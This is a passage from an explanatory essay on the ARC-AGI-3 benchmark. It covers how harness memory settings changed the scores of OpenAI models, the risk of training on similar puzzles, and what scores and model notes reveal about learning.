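In July 2026, OpenAI attributed its GPT-5.6 Sol model's score of only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 to two features of the official harness (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

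OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the visible notes that the model chooses to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories. The table shows Astra's scores at different settings for how much it reasons before acting.

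| Reasoning | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With better memory, the amount of reasoning made little difference to the score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. Oddly, with the standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning, possibly because a model without private reasoning works things out in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

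The gap suggests that the learner is the model together with its memory. Astra's weights were the same in both conditions, and the adapter contains no knowledge of the games. The adapter changes the state that Astra can use on its next move, and state also limited learning in Kirsch's much smaller networks. But memory alone isn't enough, since Sol scored only 38.3% with similar settings on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones on which Astra scored 99.9%.

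Other harnesses provide more than memory. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had developed using a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without that harness. The foundation concludes that some hand-built harnesses contain strategies that suit particular games, so part of the skill comes from the people who built them.

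Notes can also transfer skill between models. Agno, which makes software for AI agents, reports from its own figures that a small Gemini model's score rose from 37.33 to 96.42 when it was given notes written by GPT-5.6. If the notes contained the rules of the games, the small model had much less to learn by playing, so its higher score isn't evidence that it had become a better learner.

ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses because the standard one compares models under the same conditions, while the adapter is closer to how people use them. Human players also keep their thoughts from one move to the next, so the adapter gives a fairer comparison with people. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game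 attempted, plus $5 for each game completed.

### Training on similar tasks

The main objection to all these tests is that developers can prepare models for them. A developer can ask a model to invent new puzzles, check its solutions automatically, train it on the successful attempts and repeat this millions of times. A hidden puzzle may then closely resemble one from training. If so, the model only has to recognise which kind of puzzle it is, and the test measures task identification instead of task learning.

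The foundation believes this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on one puzzle. The model referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the color code ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC material. It doesn't show that the data included the hidden puzzles, or how much the training raised the model's score.

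Heavy training on similar puzzles may produce more than a stock of rules. A model trained on millions of grid puzzles might gain a real ability to learn new grid puzzles, but little else, as Kirsch's networks did with relabelled images. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises this concern, warning that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet's objection applies to both outcomes, because in both the skill comes from the data the developer supplied.

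ARC-AGI-3 has several safeguards against this. Only 25 games are public, and two further sets of 55 are hidden. The hidden games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. To keep the games distinct, the designers considered whether one program could solve two of them while being less than half as long as two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too similar. The official leaderboard also excludes systems built specifically for the test.

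This caution applies to the public games because a system can score perfectly on them without learning anything. The foundation released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which accepts self-reported results, also lists a 100% score on the public games.

These measures are effective against memorising particular games but weaker against training on a broad range of similar ones. The foundation can refuse to list a system it knows was built for the test, but it can't rule out such preparation from a model's answers. The semi-private games also pass through outside companies' servers, which creates a small risk of leaks. Astra's results are strong evidence that it can work out the rules of games it hasn't seen. It is less clear how far this ability extends beyond short grid games with fixed rules, and ARC Prize says it is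 "not claiming that it is AGI".

### What a score leaves unknown

A correct output grid doesn't show which rule the solver used. Beger and colleagues therefore tested whether models could use a puzzle's rule in five other ways: writing a program for it, judging whether new pairs followed it, inventing a pair, repairing a faulty one, and working backwards from an output to a possible input. In the grey-cell puzzle, working backwards from the output green, red, yellow should give the input right, left, middle.

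Five leading models from before the summer of 2026 solved between 63% and 89% of the ordinary puzzles, but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new hand-made puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%. Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test, because a model that independently passed each test 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning settings. It is more telling that models often contradicted a rule they had just stated correctly, which people who understood the rule would rarely do.

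Researchers can learn more from the games, because they can follow a model's notes from move to move. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize examined 160 replays along with the models' reasoning. Astra's notes recorded objects, controls and plans in a compact code it had devised. In a separate test that let it run programs, Astra played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of the patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened.

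Notes and programs like these are direct evidence of what the system has acquired and where it stores it. They are weaker evidence of how the model arrived at a rule. It might have searched through many possibilities, adapted a familiar game from its training, or done both. ARC Prize can't tell which, because it can't read the private reasoning that the adapter preserves. Researchers could test how much a model depends on its notes by changing one, for example by swapping the positions of two controls, and checking whether the model's next moves change to match. Explaining how the model wrote the note would take evidence from inside the network, like the evidence Nanda and colleagues found for addition.
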